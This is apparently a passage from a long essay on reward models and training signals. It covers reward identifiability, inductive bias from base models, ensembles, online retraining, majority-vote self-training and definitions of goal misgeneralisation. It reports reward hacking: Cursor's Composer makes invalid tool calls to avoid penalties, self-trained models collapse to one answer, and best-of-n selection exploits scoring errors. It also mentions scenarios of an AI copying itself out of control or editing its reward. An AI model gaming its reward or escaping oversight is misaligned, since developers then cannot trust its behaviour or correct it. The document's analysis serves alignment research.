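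Nobody issued a rating for C, but the reward model makes a score for C computable. Tuning then makes that score issued and effective. Early in tuning, the language model writes C about once in fifty attempts, the reward model scores it, and the score changes the language model's parameters. The score can therefore determine what the chatbot does even though nobody rated C, and only its correctness remains in doubt. In the CoinRun test levels, by contrast, the game's code could compute a reward for missing the coin, but that reward changed nothing because training was over.

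### What unlimited comparisons would leave open

The raters could have compared C as well, but Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what would remain undetermined even with unlimited data. They consider an agent that moves between states. A transition consists of a state, an action and the state that follows, and the true reward function gives every transition a number. Returns are discounted, so each later reward is multiplied by a further factor of γ. Raters compare stretches of behaviour and choose between them as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, with returns as the scores. The learner knows exactly how often they make each choice.

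In the first case, raters can compare any stretches that the environment permits, including a single transition with no behaviour at all. Doing nothing has a return of 0. If raters prefer the transition with probability *P*, its reward is therefore

*R* = (1 ÷ *b*) × log(*P* ÷ (1 − *P*))

where *b* measures how consistently they choose the better option. With *b* at 1 and *P* at 73%, the reward is 1. This recovers the reward for every possible transition and leaves no free constant, because doing nothing fixes the zero point. It says nothing about impossible transitions, such as walking through a wall. Those can have any reward at all (Theorem 3.8).

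In the second case, the learner gets only comparisons of complete histories that begin in a starting state, so it also has no information about transitions that the agent can never reach, such as those in a room behind a door that is always locked (Theorem 3.9). The reward has a second kind of freedom, which is much like the free constant for each prompt and does not affect which policy is best. We can choose a number Φ(*s*) for every state and add γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′. In the return of a complete history, these additions cancel except for −Φ(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the starting state. If Φ is the same for all starting states, every return changes by the same amount and no comparison changes.

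These results are favourable to the learner because they require raters to make mistakes at exactly the assumed rate. The learner uses that rate to infer how large the difference in reward is. If raters never made mistakes and always preferred A to B, the difference could be 1 or 100. Skalse and Abate (*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) think that no realistic model of how human preferences lead to human behaviour will be completely accurate, except possibly in very narrow domains.

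Undetermined rewards cause trouble when the environment changes. If somebody unlocks the door after training, the agent can enter a room whose rewards no comparison constrained. Skalse and colleagues note that when the reachable states are very different from those in training, there can be no guarantees about the learned reward, and it will mostly depend on the learning algorithm's *inductive bias*, its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

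For some kinds of data, a much smaller change is enough. A delivery robot might learn by watching an expert choose routes. In the training city, a shortcut makes the parcel early half the time and late half the time. The true reward is 2 for early and 0 for late, an average of 1. A reward of −8 for early and 10 for late also averages 1. An expert who chooses by average reward would behave identically under both, so the robot can't tell from watching which reward is the true one. In a second city with less traffic, the shortcut is early 90% of the time. Its average there is 1.8 under the true reward but −6.2 under the other, so a robot that had learned the other reward would avoid the shortcut.

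Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues makes this general. It covers every combination of state and action whose outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment than in training. For any average rewards assigned to these combinations, some reward function has exactly those averages in the new environment and still fits the training data perfectly. The theorem applies to any data that depend on rewards only through the average return of each action, including demonstrations by experts who choose well but imperfectly. It does not cover the comparisons in the two earlier theorems, because raters could compare an early delivery with a late one directly. It also requires the reward to depend on the state that follows an action. If the reward could depend only on the starting point and the choice of the shortcut, the shortcut would have the same reward whatever its outcome, so there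 would be no way to shift reward between outcomes.

Chatbot answers are an easier case in principle. Adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text, and a language model can produce any text, so unlimited comparisons would determine every score apart from the constant. In practice, reward models learn from thousands or perhaps millions of comparisons, which cover only a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so inductive bias has to determine the other scores.

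### Love and freedom

Reward models get much of their inductive bias from language models. Developers usually start with a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, change it to output a single number, and continue training it on comparisons.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten publicly available reward models on answers that raters are unlikely to have seen. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That meant about 256,000 answers for models based on Google's Gemma and 128,000 for those based on Meta's Llama 3. Every token got a score, including scraps of computer code, emoji and blank space. One small Gemma-based model gave "LOVE" 4.56 and "killers" −9.31, which seems reasonable, but it also gave "pathologist" −9.25.

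The ten models differed considerably, even though their developers had trained them for similar purposes. Christian and colleagues also compared the scores with judgements that internet users had volunteered about concepts, people and things, and found some agreement. But the models undervalued references to certain identity groups. The researchers suspect this is a side effect of training models to be harmless. If many of the training answers that mention a group are insults, a network can learn to lower its score for the group's name.

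One developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data. The one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one based on Llama to variations of "Freedom". To investigate this difference, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from a Gemma model and a Llama model, each with two to three billion parameters, using identical data and settings (*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*). Every thousand steps, they checked how the models ranked two groups of words that psychologists use to describe values. Words for *agency*, such as "success" and "ability", concern individual goals, and words for *communion*, such as "family" and "friendship", concern relationships.

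The Llama-based model ranked agency words higher, and the Gemma-based model ranked communion words higher. During training on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed over the first 4,000 of 9,578 steps and then stayed roughly constant. The source of the comparisons made little difference, but with about 100,000 or more, the gap between Gemma and Llama became much smaller. A third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma, and its gap from the other two did not close after 100,000 comparisons. A large gap also remained between Gemma-based and Llama-based models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, but their method deliberately preserves more of the original language model, so this is not a clean test of the amount of data.

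Before any rater was involved, the original language models already gave higher probabilities to the same kinds of words. In all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes, Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love".

Neither ranking is a mistake, because people disagree about whether love or freedom is greater. The comparisons didn't settle the question, so each reward model's preference came largely from the text it was trained on before the comparisons. The earlier cases also didn't determine Lean's value for division by zero, but Lean's designers chose zero knowingly. The reward models' developers chose a base model, probably for its performance, and its preferences came with it. The effect is moderate, and the evidence comes mainly from one-word answers, although the earlier token study found similar patterns in somewhat longer ones.

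Reward models with the same design and data can score the same text differently. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues trained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of training text. They turned each version into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The models were almost equally accurate on held-out data from the training distribution. The largest reward models for summaries averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

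The researchers then used each reward model to pick the best of 16 new outputs from a language model. Two reward models from different versions of T5 gave the highest score to different outputs more than half the time, both for summaries and for chatbot answers. Some of these may have been near ties, but the models also gave clearly lower scores to the outputs that other models scored highest. When the researchers tuned a language model on one reward model, the 25 reward models' scores for its outputs agreed even less. These networks are small by current standards, but the disagreement did not disappear as they grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

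In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models independently with the same data and settings. The models' scores for one ordinary answer about who created Superman varied widely. Part of that spread may be harmless, because models trained on comparisons can differ by a constant on each prompt and still rank its answers in the same order.

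### How well reward models generalise

A defender of reward models can reply that the models work well on new texts. In the example with A, B and C, the ratings are equally consistent with scores of 5 and −5 for C. But if C is a string of insults, a real reward model will almost certainly give it a low score, because the network has processed many insults and many comparisons in which raters rejected something similar. On this view, the example shows only that bad extensions are possible, and training usually finds a good one.

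The best evidence for this comes from tests with independently established answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. For most prompts, a reward model has to score the one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The researchers used a program to check whether answers followed instructions such as avoiding the letter "u", and they verified the answers to the mathematics questions by hand.

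The best reward model scored 84.1 out of 100 on average, with 98.4 for recognising answers that stayed on topic and 66.3 for precise instructions. Malik and colleagues also had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 candidate answers on seven other tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming and following instructions. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. A reward model could not do this well on mostly new prompts if the scores it gave were arbitrary.

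The base model's influence often makes this possible. Malik and colleagues trained some reward models themselves, and those built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters judged mathematics better than those built on Llama models with 70 billion. Qwen models are known to be strong at mathematics. A reward model can inherit knowledge from its base model, as it inherits a preference for love or freedom.

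So the defender is right about a wide range of texts. But this success is an empirical fact about particular networks. It doesn't follow from their being total functions, since a network with random parameters also returns a number for every text and would score about 25 on most of this benchmark. The benchmark can establish correct values only because someone supplied the right answers, which were missing for C.

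Reward models do worse on other tests. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether 24 leading reward models could pick the answer that suits a particular user's preferences, and the best succeeded only 49.27% of the time. People prefer different answers to many prompts, so a reward model that has learned what raters like on average may be wrong about an individual. On a benchmark of known biases, *RM-Distiller* (2026) found that an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model relied on superficial patterns and did very badly, while a model trained with the help of a text-generating language model did much better.

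Training can also help in one area and hurt in another. *RM-OPD* (2026) studied generative reward models, language models that judge answers by writing text. Its model was trained to judge three specialist areas but not ordinary chat, yet it was 1.6 percentage points more accurate on chat than the untrained version. A simpler way of combining the same areas made the model 1.3 points less accurate on chat, though it did better on one test of creative writing.

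The hardest test of a reward model is to tune a language model on its scores. Malik and colleagues did this with 17 reward models. Reward models with moderate to good benchmark scores produced language models of about the same quality, as long as the reward model and the language model had the same origins. When the two came from different lines of models, or the reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompts, the results were much worse, even for reward models near the top of the benchmark.

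Tuning is harder for a reward model than a benchmark is, because tuning changes which texts the model has to score. A benchmark contains a fixed set of answers, but a language model in training learns to produce whatever gets a high score, including answers that get one by mistake. If a reward model scores 99 kinds of unusual answer correctly and one kind far too high, tuning will tend to make the language model produce that one kind. Average accuracy on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the scores that will affect tuning most.

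### Disagreement as a warning

An ordinary reward model outputs scores without indicating which ones are reliable, so its 5 for C looks no less reliable than its 1 for A. The most common remedy is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and check where their scores differ. One model might score A, B and C at 1, 0 and −5, while another scores them at 1, 0 and 5. Their scores match for A and B, which raters compared, but differ for C.

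The developers still have to turn the two scores for C into one before they can tune a language model. Hahami and colleagues show that three common ways of doing this are limits or approximations of a single formula:

−β × log(average of exp(−*r* ÷ β))

The formula describes an imaginary adversary who shifts probability towards the lower scores but is penalised for doing so. The result approaches the average score as β grows and the minimum score as β nears 0. If the possible scores follow a bell curve, the result is the average minus the variance divided by 2β. With β at 1, the four versions treat C as follows.

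| Rule | Combined score for C | How often the tuned model writes C |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 1.1% |
| Full formula | −4.3 | 0.015% |
| Minimum | −5 | 0.007% |
| Average minus variance ÷ 2 | −25 | Practically never |

The last rule gives C a far lower score than either member did. Hahami and colleagues warn of this when β is small, and say that no set of beliefs based on the ensemble's scores could justify it.

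All four rules make C rarer than it was in the reference model. This is useful if C is an insult, but not if it is the best of the three answers. The low score reflects ignorance about C rather than an estimate of what raters would think of it, as with the robot that avoids both lava and gold under inverse reward design.

The members also need a common zero point. If the second member's scores were (11, 10, 15), it would rank the answers as before, but the two members would seem to disagree by 10 points about A and B as well. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty to the training loss, which pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

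Ensembles do improve results. Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of several candidate summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the picks with the original language model's output. Picks by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average. Picks by ensembles of five won 87.3% of the time when the members shared a pretrained model, and 90% when the members were pretrained separately, which made them more varied and their disagreement more useful.

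Banerjee and colleagues developed a tuning method that holds the language model closer to its starting point on answers whose scores vary more across the ensemble. In a simulation with three possible answers, ordinary tuning left the model worse than before in 39% of runs, compared with 0.15% for their method. The simulation assumes that errors in the scores are independent, average to zero and have a known typical size.

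Those assumptions fail when all the members make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues tuned a chatbot for helpfulness on an ensemble, and about half of its answers were then lists. In the human preference data, only about 8% of answers were lists, and lists were no more common among the preferred answers than among the rejected ones. Three of the five members produced the same habit when used alone. In another task, summaries doubled in length. In a third, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. The members agreed in all of these cases, so comparing their scores did not reveal the problem.

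Eisenstein and colleagues explain this by noting that the scores from an ensemble's members tend to differ most on borderline cases. Their scores can be very close on inputs far from the training data, because the members all extend the same pattern in the same direction. Ten models trained on small numbers in the earlier tripling example would likewise all predict 30 for an input of 10, even where the correct answer is 15.

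Another approach measures how unfamiliar a text is. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose internal representations in the reward model are far from those of the starting language model's answers. This could flag a chatbot that begins to write everything as lists, even if every reward model gives those lists high scores. But it works only if the network represents the relevant difference, which can fail, as it did when the Lavaland classifier assigned lava to a familiar terrain. The method may also penalise good answers because they are unfamiliar.

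A precaution in one stage of training does not always help in the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that a reasoning model kept close to its reference model during training on stored data exploited errors in its reward more when it later trained on its own new answers.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compared several ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Each method gives a range for every score, and a prediction counts as confident if the ranges for two answers do not overlap. The size of the network and the model it started from mattered most, which is further evidence of the base model's influence. The researchers checked the accuracy of the ranges against preferences that people had expressed. This check is impossible for answers that nobody has compared, where developers most need to know whether to believe the estimate.

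Developers can respond to a warning by asking people. *RewardUQ* describes methods that use uncertainty to choose which answers raters should compare next. If an ensemble disagreed about C, the developers could have raters compare it with B. If the raters preferred B 73% of the time, the score of C would be about −1, and the tuned model would write C 0.4% of the time. But with this method, raters see only the answers that the ensemble is unsure about. If every member confidently gives a list a high score, the developers won't ask raters whether they want a list.

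## Signals that continue after release

Developers usually stop computing a training signal at release, or stop using it to change the model, but the signal doesn't require this. People can react to a released model's answers, a program can score them, and developers can use the results in further training. The table shows three arrangements in which a signal continues.

| Arrangement | Source of the number | Inputs that get one | Does it change the parameters? |
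|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on users' reactions | What people do with the output | Those that users bring and react to | Yes, hours later |
| Rewarding agreement | The model's own answers to the same question | Any question whose answers a program can compare | Yes |
| Choosing among outputs | A reward model | Any text short enough for the network | No |

### Retraining on users' reactions

Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its autocompletion model, Tab, on whether programmers accept or reject its suggestions. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next one takes 1.5 to 2 hours. One version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

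Cursor now does something similar with Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the parameters, tests the result and releases it. In trials comparing versions on real users, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%.

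Some developers keep training models on users' reactions after release, partly because simulated training environments reproduce a computer much better than they reproduce the person using it. Users' reactions come from the situations in which the model actually works, so rewards that nobody had assigned before release are now assigned and used to update the model.

These values can still be wrong or missing. At first, the developers discarded every attempt in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file, so the reward had no value for those attempts. On tasks where it was likely to fail, Composer learned to make invalid calls because they avoided the risk of a negative reward. The developers then gave such calls a negative reward, whose value they had to choose themselves because the earlier rewards didn't determine it.

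Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Its editing rate fell until the developers noticed and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose such tricks, whereas a simulated test would just record a higher score. They say a higher reward means a better model if the reward "truly captures what users want". But a reward based on whether programmers keep an edit may miss a security flaw that nobody finds for a year.

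### When late feedback is enough

*Outer vs inner misalignment* also considers models that keep learning after release, when developers can reward or penalise behaviour in new situations. If a few corrections would have changed the model's goals and prevented a bad outcome, Ngo mainly blames the rewards given during deployment. If the goals would persist despite many penalties, Ngo blames earlier rewards or the model's inductive biases. Ngo finds both possibilities plausible. Very capable models may learn quickly from feedback, but a model might learn from a penalty only that people catch this kind of misbehaviour, and keep its goal.

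Goals might take ten training steps to change, or 100,000. To judge whether they change fast enough, Ngo uses a condition from Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, which compares the speed of correction with the speed at which a model can cause a catastrophe. A setting is *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters much. If one decision can do at most ρ damage, and a model makes *k* decisions before feedback on the first one changes it, the damage before any correction is at most about ρ*k*. For Tab, *k* is roughly 25 to 33 million requests, but ρ is usually tiny because a programmer can ignore a bad suggestion.

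In a low-stakes setting, developers don't need to know in advance how the objective applies to every new situation. The model may behave badly for a while when conditions change, but retraining on the new cases corrects it. If the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley, the total shortfall over *T* decisions grows at most in proportion to √*T*, so the limit on the average shortfall per decision falls to a tenth when *T* grows a hundredfold. Neural networks have more complicated losses, so for them a similar result is reasonable to expect but not proven. The argument also assumes that the feedback is correct when it arrives.

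Late feedback is not enough when a single decision can do irreversible harm. *Reward Function Design* gives the examples of a plan to copy an AI system out of its developers' control and a plan to edit its reward function. The system chooses between plans using its learned estimate of their value, and the reward corrects that estimate only after the system has carried out a plan, which is too late in these cases. Feedback also arrives later when tasks are longer. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours between responses.

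### Rewards that need no label

A model's agreement with itself is easier to obtain than users' reactions, because it requires no people at all. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, train a language model on questions without answers as follows:

1. The model writes 64 responses to a question, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and finds the most common one.
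3. Each response with that answer gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters using 32 of the responses, and the process repeats with the updated model.

Developers can compute this reward on the questions they want answered, including ones that nobody can solve, so it is a good test of whether being computable everywhere is enough.

In early experiments, Zuo and colleagues applied the method to a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, using the problems from AIME 2024, a competition for American school students, without their solutions. The model's accuracy on those problems rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On another set, MATH-500, it rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, close to the result of training on the true answers. On graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. The trained model's single answers were also more accurate than the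 original model's majority votes, which had seemed to be an upper limit.

On AIME 2024, the majority answer was initially correct for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the wrong answers being scattered. Suppose the correct answer is 5 and ten responses give 3, 3, 3, 5, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9. The majority answer is 3, so three wrong responses get a reward of 1 and the correct one gets a 0. The other six responses are wrong and get a 0, so six of the ten rewards are correct.

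This can't be the whole explanation, because the only responses rewarded on that problem are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that with typical batch sizes, a problem's own rewards account for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on it. The rest comes from the other problems, since all problems share the same parameters. Rewards for wrong answers push the parameters in different directions and largely cancel out, while rewards for correct answers push partly in a common direction. In one batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, but the combined update still made correct responses more likely on 82% of them.

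Wilson and colleagues also flipped some of the true rewards. Flipping up to 30% of them at random didn't change the direction of the update, but flipping the same share by the same rule on every problem ruined it. A self-made reward can therefore be wrong on many questions and still improve a model, provided the reward's mistakes have little in common. Even so, the model trained on true answers had more accurate majority votes in the end.

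### Agreement on wrong answers

Majority-vote training on a single question strengthens whichever answer the model already prefers. Let *p* be the probability of the majority answer, and β the weight of the penalty for moving away from the current model. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that fully optimising the reward would change this probability to

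*p*′ = *p* e^(1/β) ÷ (*p* e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

With β = 1, an answer's probability rises from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Actual training steps are smaller but move it in the same direction. The formula doesn't include whether the answer is correct, so the model becomes more confident in its answer either way, like the classifier that labelled a chair with its own most likely class. He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using a related reward for confidence. In 22 cases, training didn't change whether the model's preferred answer was right.

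When a model's most likely answer is wrong, collecting more votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one 40% of the time, a majority of 3 responses is correct 35% of the time, and a majority of 65 only about 5% of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this error from the error caused by sampling too few responses. More responses remove the sampling error, but detecting a wrong majority generally requires information from outside the model.

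With long training on many problems, the model can stop answering the questions. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues used majority-vote rewards on 17,398 mathematics problems. At first, accuracy on separate tests rose about as fast as in training with true answers. After about 400 to 600 steps, accuracy began to fall and the reward jumped. The model was now writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that always giving the same answer earns the highest possible reward, because the model's answers then always agree.

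In experiments by He and colleagues, training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and failed with 512 or more, over the same number of steps. When they trained the model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong, it settled on wrong answers to those problems but improved on other tests.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains the effect of size with a mathematical model in which each problem has its own parameter and all the problems share one other parameter. The shared parameter might represent a general preference for one answer. With more problems, each one gets a smaller share of the training and takes longer to settle on its own answer, so the shared preference has more time to grow. Above a critical number of problems, the shared preference dominates. When Ding removed the shared direction from a small neural network, the collapse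 did not occur.

Rewards for confidence fail in other ways. He et al. found that rewarding a response's total probability led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led to repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict. They tuned five such methods, including majority voting, and nearly all settings eventually made the model worse.

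One problem is that the reward changes with the model. The same answer to the same question can earn 1 early in training and 0 later, once the majority answer has changed. Shafayat and colleagues made training more stable by taking the majority answers from the original model and keeping them fixed. This stops the standard from drifting, but the mistakes in those answers remain.

Other remedies get correct values from an outside source. Shafayat and colleagues used a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), training became stable when the researchers left out wrong majority answers, which they could identify only because they had the true ones. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to check answers, so a common mistake doesn't necessarily win the vote.

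A majority-vote reward can be computed for every training question, and in each case it is issued and affects training. But it also gives full reward to a model that ignores the questions, so being able to compute a reward everywhere doesn't necessarily mean that a model that earns it has succeeded.

### Choosing among outputs

A reward model can also stay in use after release without changing any parameters. In best-of-*n* sampling, it scores *n* responses to each new prompt, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Malik and colleagues used this method with 16 responses.

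Choosing the response with the highest score, like tuning, tends to favour the reward model's mistakes. Suppose 1% of a language model's responses are bad but score higher than any good one. The user receives one of these 1% of the time when the model generates a single response, 15% of the time when there are 16 to choose from, and more than 99% of the time when there are 512. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to an auction, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under certain conditions, as the number of responses grows, the true quality of the chosen response either moves in one direction or reverses direction exactly once.

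In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found that the accuracy of a language model with 3 billion parameters fell when its answer was chosen by score from too many responses. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 responses. On a harder and more varied set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Lowering the scores of responses that looked unlike the model's typical ones raised accuracy with 512 responses to 81.1% and 11.0%, respectively. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same problem in models that control robots, where choosing from more actions makes it more likely that the chosen action has an overestimated score.

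Unlike a user's reaction, a run-time score arrives before the user acts on the answer. But for a new kind of response, the score is only a prediction of what people would say about it. People can give their actual verdict only after the model has responded, and that verdict may be wrong.

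## What the answer does to the definition of pseudo-alignment

Developers can sometimes work out what reward a model would have earned in a new situation. A commenter under Rohin Shah's post argued that it is silly to classify the model's failures by that reward, because nobody applied it and so it had no influence on the finished model. Shah agreed that this was another good reason to distrust such classifications. Pseudo-alignment depends on comparing a model's objective with the base objective outside training, so the objection counts against the concept even where the base objective has a value for every input.

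### Values that never reached the model

The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow diagonal line illustrates the objection. Its reward could have come from a program that rewards reaching lines or from one that rewards reaching yellow things. Both programs return the same numbers in the training mazes. If engineers trained one agent with each program and kept everything else the same, including the random seed, the two agents would be identical.

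In the test mazes, both agents go for the yellow gem. Suppose the designers dislike this. Under the first framing in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, the agent trained with the "yellow" program has a badly specified reward, because that program gives a high reward for going for the gem. The agent trained with the "line" program has learned the wrong goal, because that program gives no reward for the gem. But the two agents have the same parameters and received the same rewards during training, so the two labels can't reflect different causes. Shah points out that if feedback is wrong only on inputs that never came up in training, correcting it produces the same model.

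The reply is that a value can describe or grade behaviour without having caused it. Suppose someone learns to drive in a town with no roundabouts and later drives the wrong way round one. The rule about roundabouts had no effect on the lessons, but the driver still broke it. To explain the mistake, we would look at the streets where the driver practised. Similarly, the CoinRun agent did miss a coin worth 10 points, and it did so because the coin was always at the right-hand end in training.

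A grade can also change a model's behaviour if developers act on it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. Because other mazes are rare, ordinary training may never correct a mouse that always goes to the corner. The paper proposes adding an adversary, a program that chooses the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary chooses mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, and the rewards there change the mouse's behaviour. The method assumes that the reward is reliable in those mazes.

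This reply justifies saying that a model departed from a standard, but not that the reward or the way the model generalised caused the departure. It also leaves open which standard to use. The rule about roundabouts applies to the driver because it is the law, whatever the lessons covered. By contrast, Hubinger and colleagues define the base objective as the criterion used in training to select between models. Their definition of pseudo-alignment then uses it as a standard in situations where it played no part in selection. In CoinRun, the same few lines of code can serve as both the selection criterion and the standard for new situations. When the training signal is a finite record of ratings or next words, that standard has to come from something other than the record.

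### What each definition needs

Pseudo-alignment in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues requires the model to have an internal objective and the base objective to have a value in the new situation. Langosco and colleagues drop the first requirement. They say that an agent's goal has misgeneralised if it earns a low reward in the new environment while still acting like something that pursues a goal. To test the second condition, they take the agent's path τ and calculate

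*p*(τ, agent) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) × η(*R*)

where the sum runs over possible reward functions, *p*(τ | *R*) is the probability of the path if the agent pursues *R*, and η(*R*) is the prior probability of *R*. A similar sum over fixed policies that pursue nothing gives *p*(τ, device). The agent counts as goal-directed if the first number is larger on average.

Suppose the only possible goals are the coin and the right-hand end of the level, each with a prior of 0.5. An agent runs past a coin within easy reach. This path has a probability of 0.2 if the agent wants to reach the end and 0.01 if it wants the coin, so *p*(τ, agent) is 0.105. If *p*(τ, device) is 0.001, the agent is goal-directed, and Bayes' rule gives a 95% probability that its goal is the right-hand end. These calculations don't use the training reward, which matters only for the low-reward condition. Langosco and colleagues can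 apply that condition because they define the reward on all valid states and actions from the start.

*Goal Misgeneralization* extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning. Under its definition, the model must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that a little extra tuning would make it perform well there, but its behaviour must fit some other goal. The scoring function used in training supplies the intended goal. This function scores a model on a dataset, so applying it to a new situation requires new data, including any targets or rewards.

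Two of the paper's examples differ in where the standard comes from. In one, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers swapped in a bot that used the wrong order, the agent followed it even though the agent could observe the negative rewards it was collecting. The environment issued these rewards during the test, so nobody had to guess their values.

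The other example has no reward. The researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions with two unknowns. In each, the model asked for both values and then gave the answer. Asked to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?" The ten dialogues fit "ask for whatever is unknown" and "ask at least one question" equally well. The extra question is a mistake because the prompt also included a written instruction to give the answer when the model knew all the values.

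Another approach looks only at training. Ngo also proposes asking whether the misbehaviour was caused mainly by incorrect training rewards or by inductive biases. If correcting a few rewards would have prevented it, the rewards were the main cause. Ngo calls this a rough classification because both factors contribute to every action. Shah discusses the same idea as root-cause analysis and objects that there is often no single root cause.

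Shah also considers a classification based on generalisation, in which a failure is one of outer alignment if the feedback on the training data was bad, and one of inner alignment if the feedback was good but the model generalised badly. A commenter asked about a model that causes a catastrophe while it is still training, with good feedback and no change in the kind of situation it meets. Shah suggested choosing the moment when the model begins to carry out its plan and treating everything before it as training. *Goal Misgeneralization* takes a similar approach to an agent that never stops learning and cuts down all the trees it depends on, counting the agent's whole past at each step as its training data.

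These approaches don't need the value of the training reward in the new situation. But somebody must still judge that the model misbehaved there, which requires a correct value from some other source.

### Three failures compared

The table applies the definitions to the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin, a next-word predictor that gives a fluent but false answer to a user's new question, and the pull-request system that builds human farms. Shah's objective-based classification compares what the designers wanted, the objective they used to build the system, and the objective that best describes its behaviour. It shares a row with Ngo's first framing because both apply only if the objective used to build the system has a value in the new situation.

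| Definition | CoinRun agent | Next-word predictor | Pull-request system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Clear, if the agent has an internal objective | Missing, unless someone supplies the next word | Depends on whether the objective is useful code or merged code |
| Langosco and colleagues | Clear: wrong goal | Missing: no reward | Depends on the same choice |
| *Goal Misgeneralization* | Clear: wrong goal | Depends on the intended goal | Depends on whether the score covers coerced merges |
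| Ngo's first framing; Shah's objective-based classification | Clear: wrong goal | Missing, unless someone supplies the next word | Depends on whether the objective is useful code or merged code |
| Shah's generalisation-based classification | Clear: good feedback, bad generalisation | Depends on whether false text counts as bad feedback | Depends on whether good feedback considers the system's reasons |
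| Ngo's next framing; Shah's root-cause analysis | Clear: inductive biases | Depends on which changes to the training text would have prevented the answer | Depends on whether different rewards would have prevented the farms |

CoinRun is a clear case under every definition, which makes it a good example of goal misgeneralisation but a poor test of the definitions. The last two rows replace a question about rewards in new situations with other questions, but answering those also requires a choice or a hypothetical. For example, a false sentence in the training text is a bad answer, even though each of its words was the actual next word.

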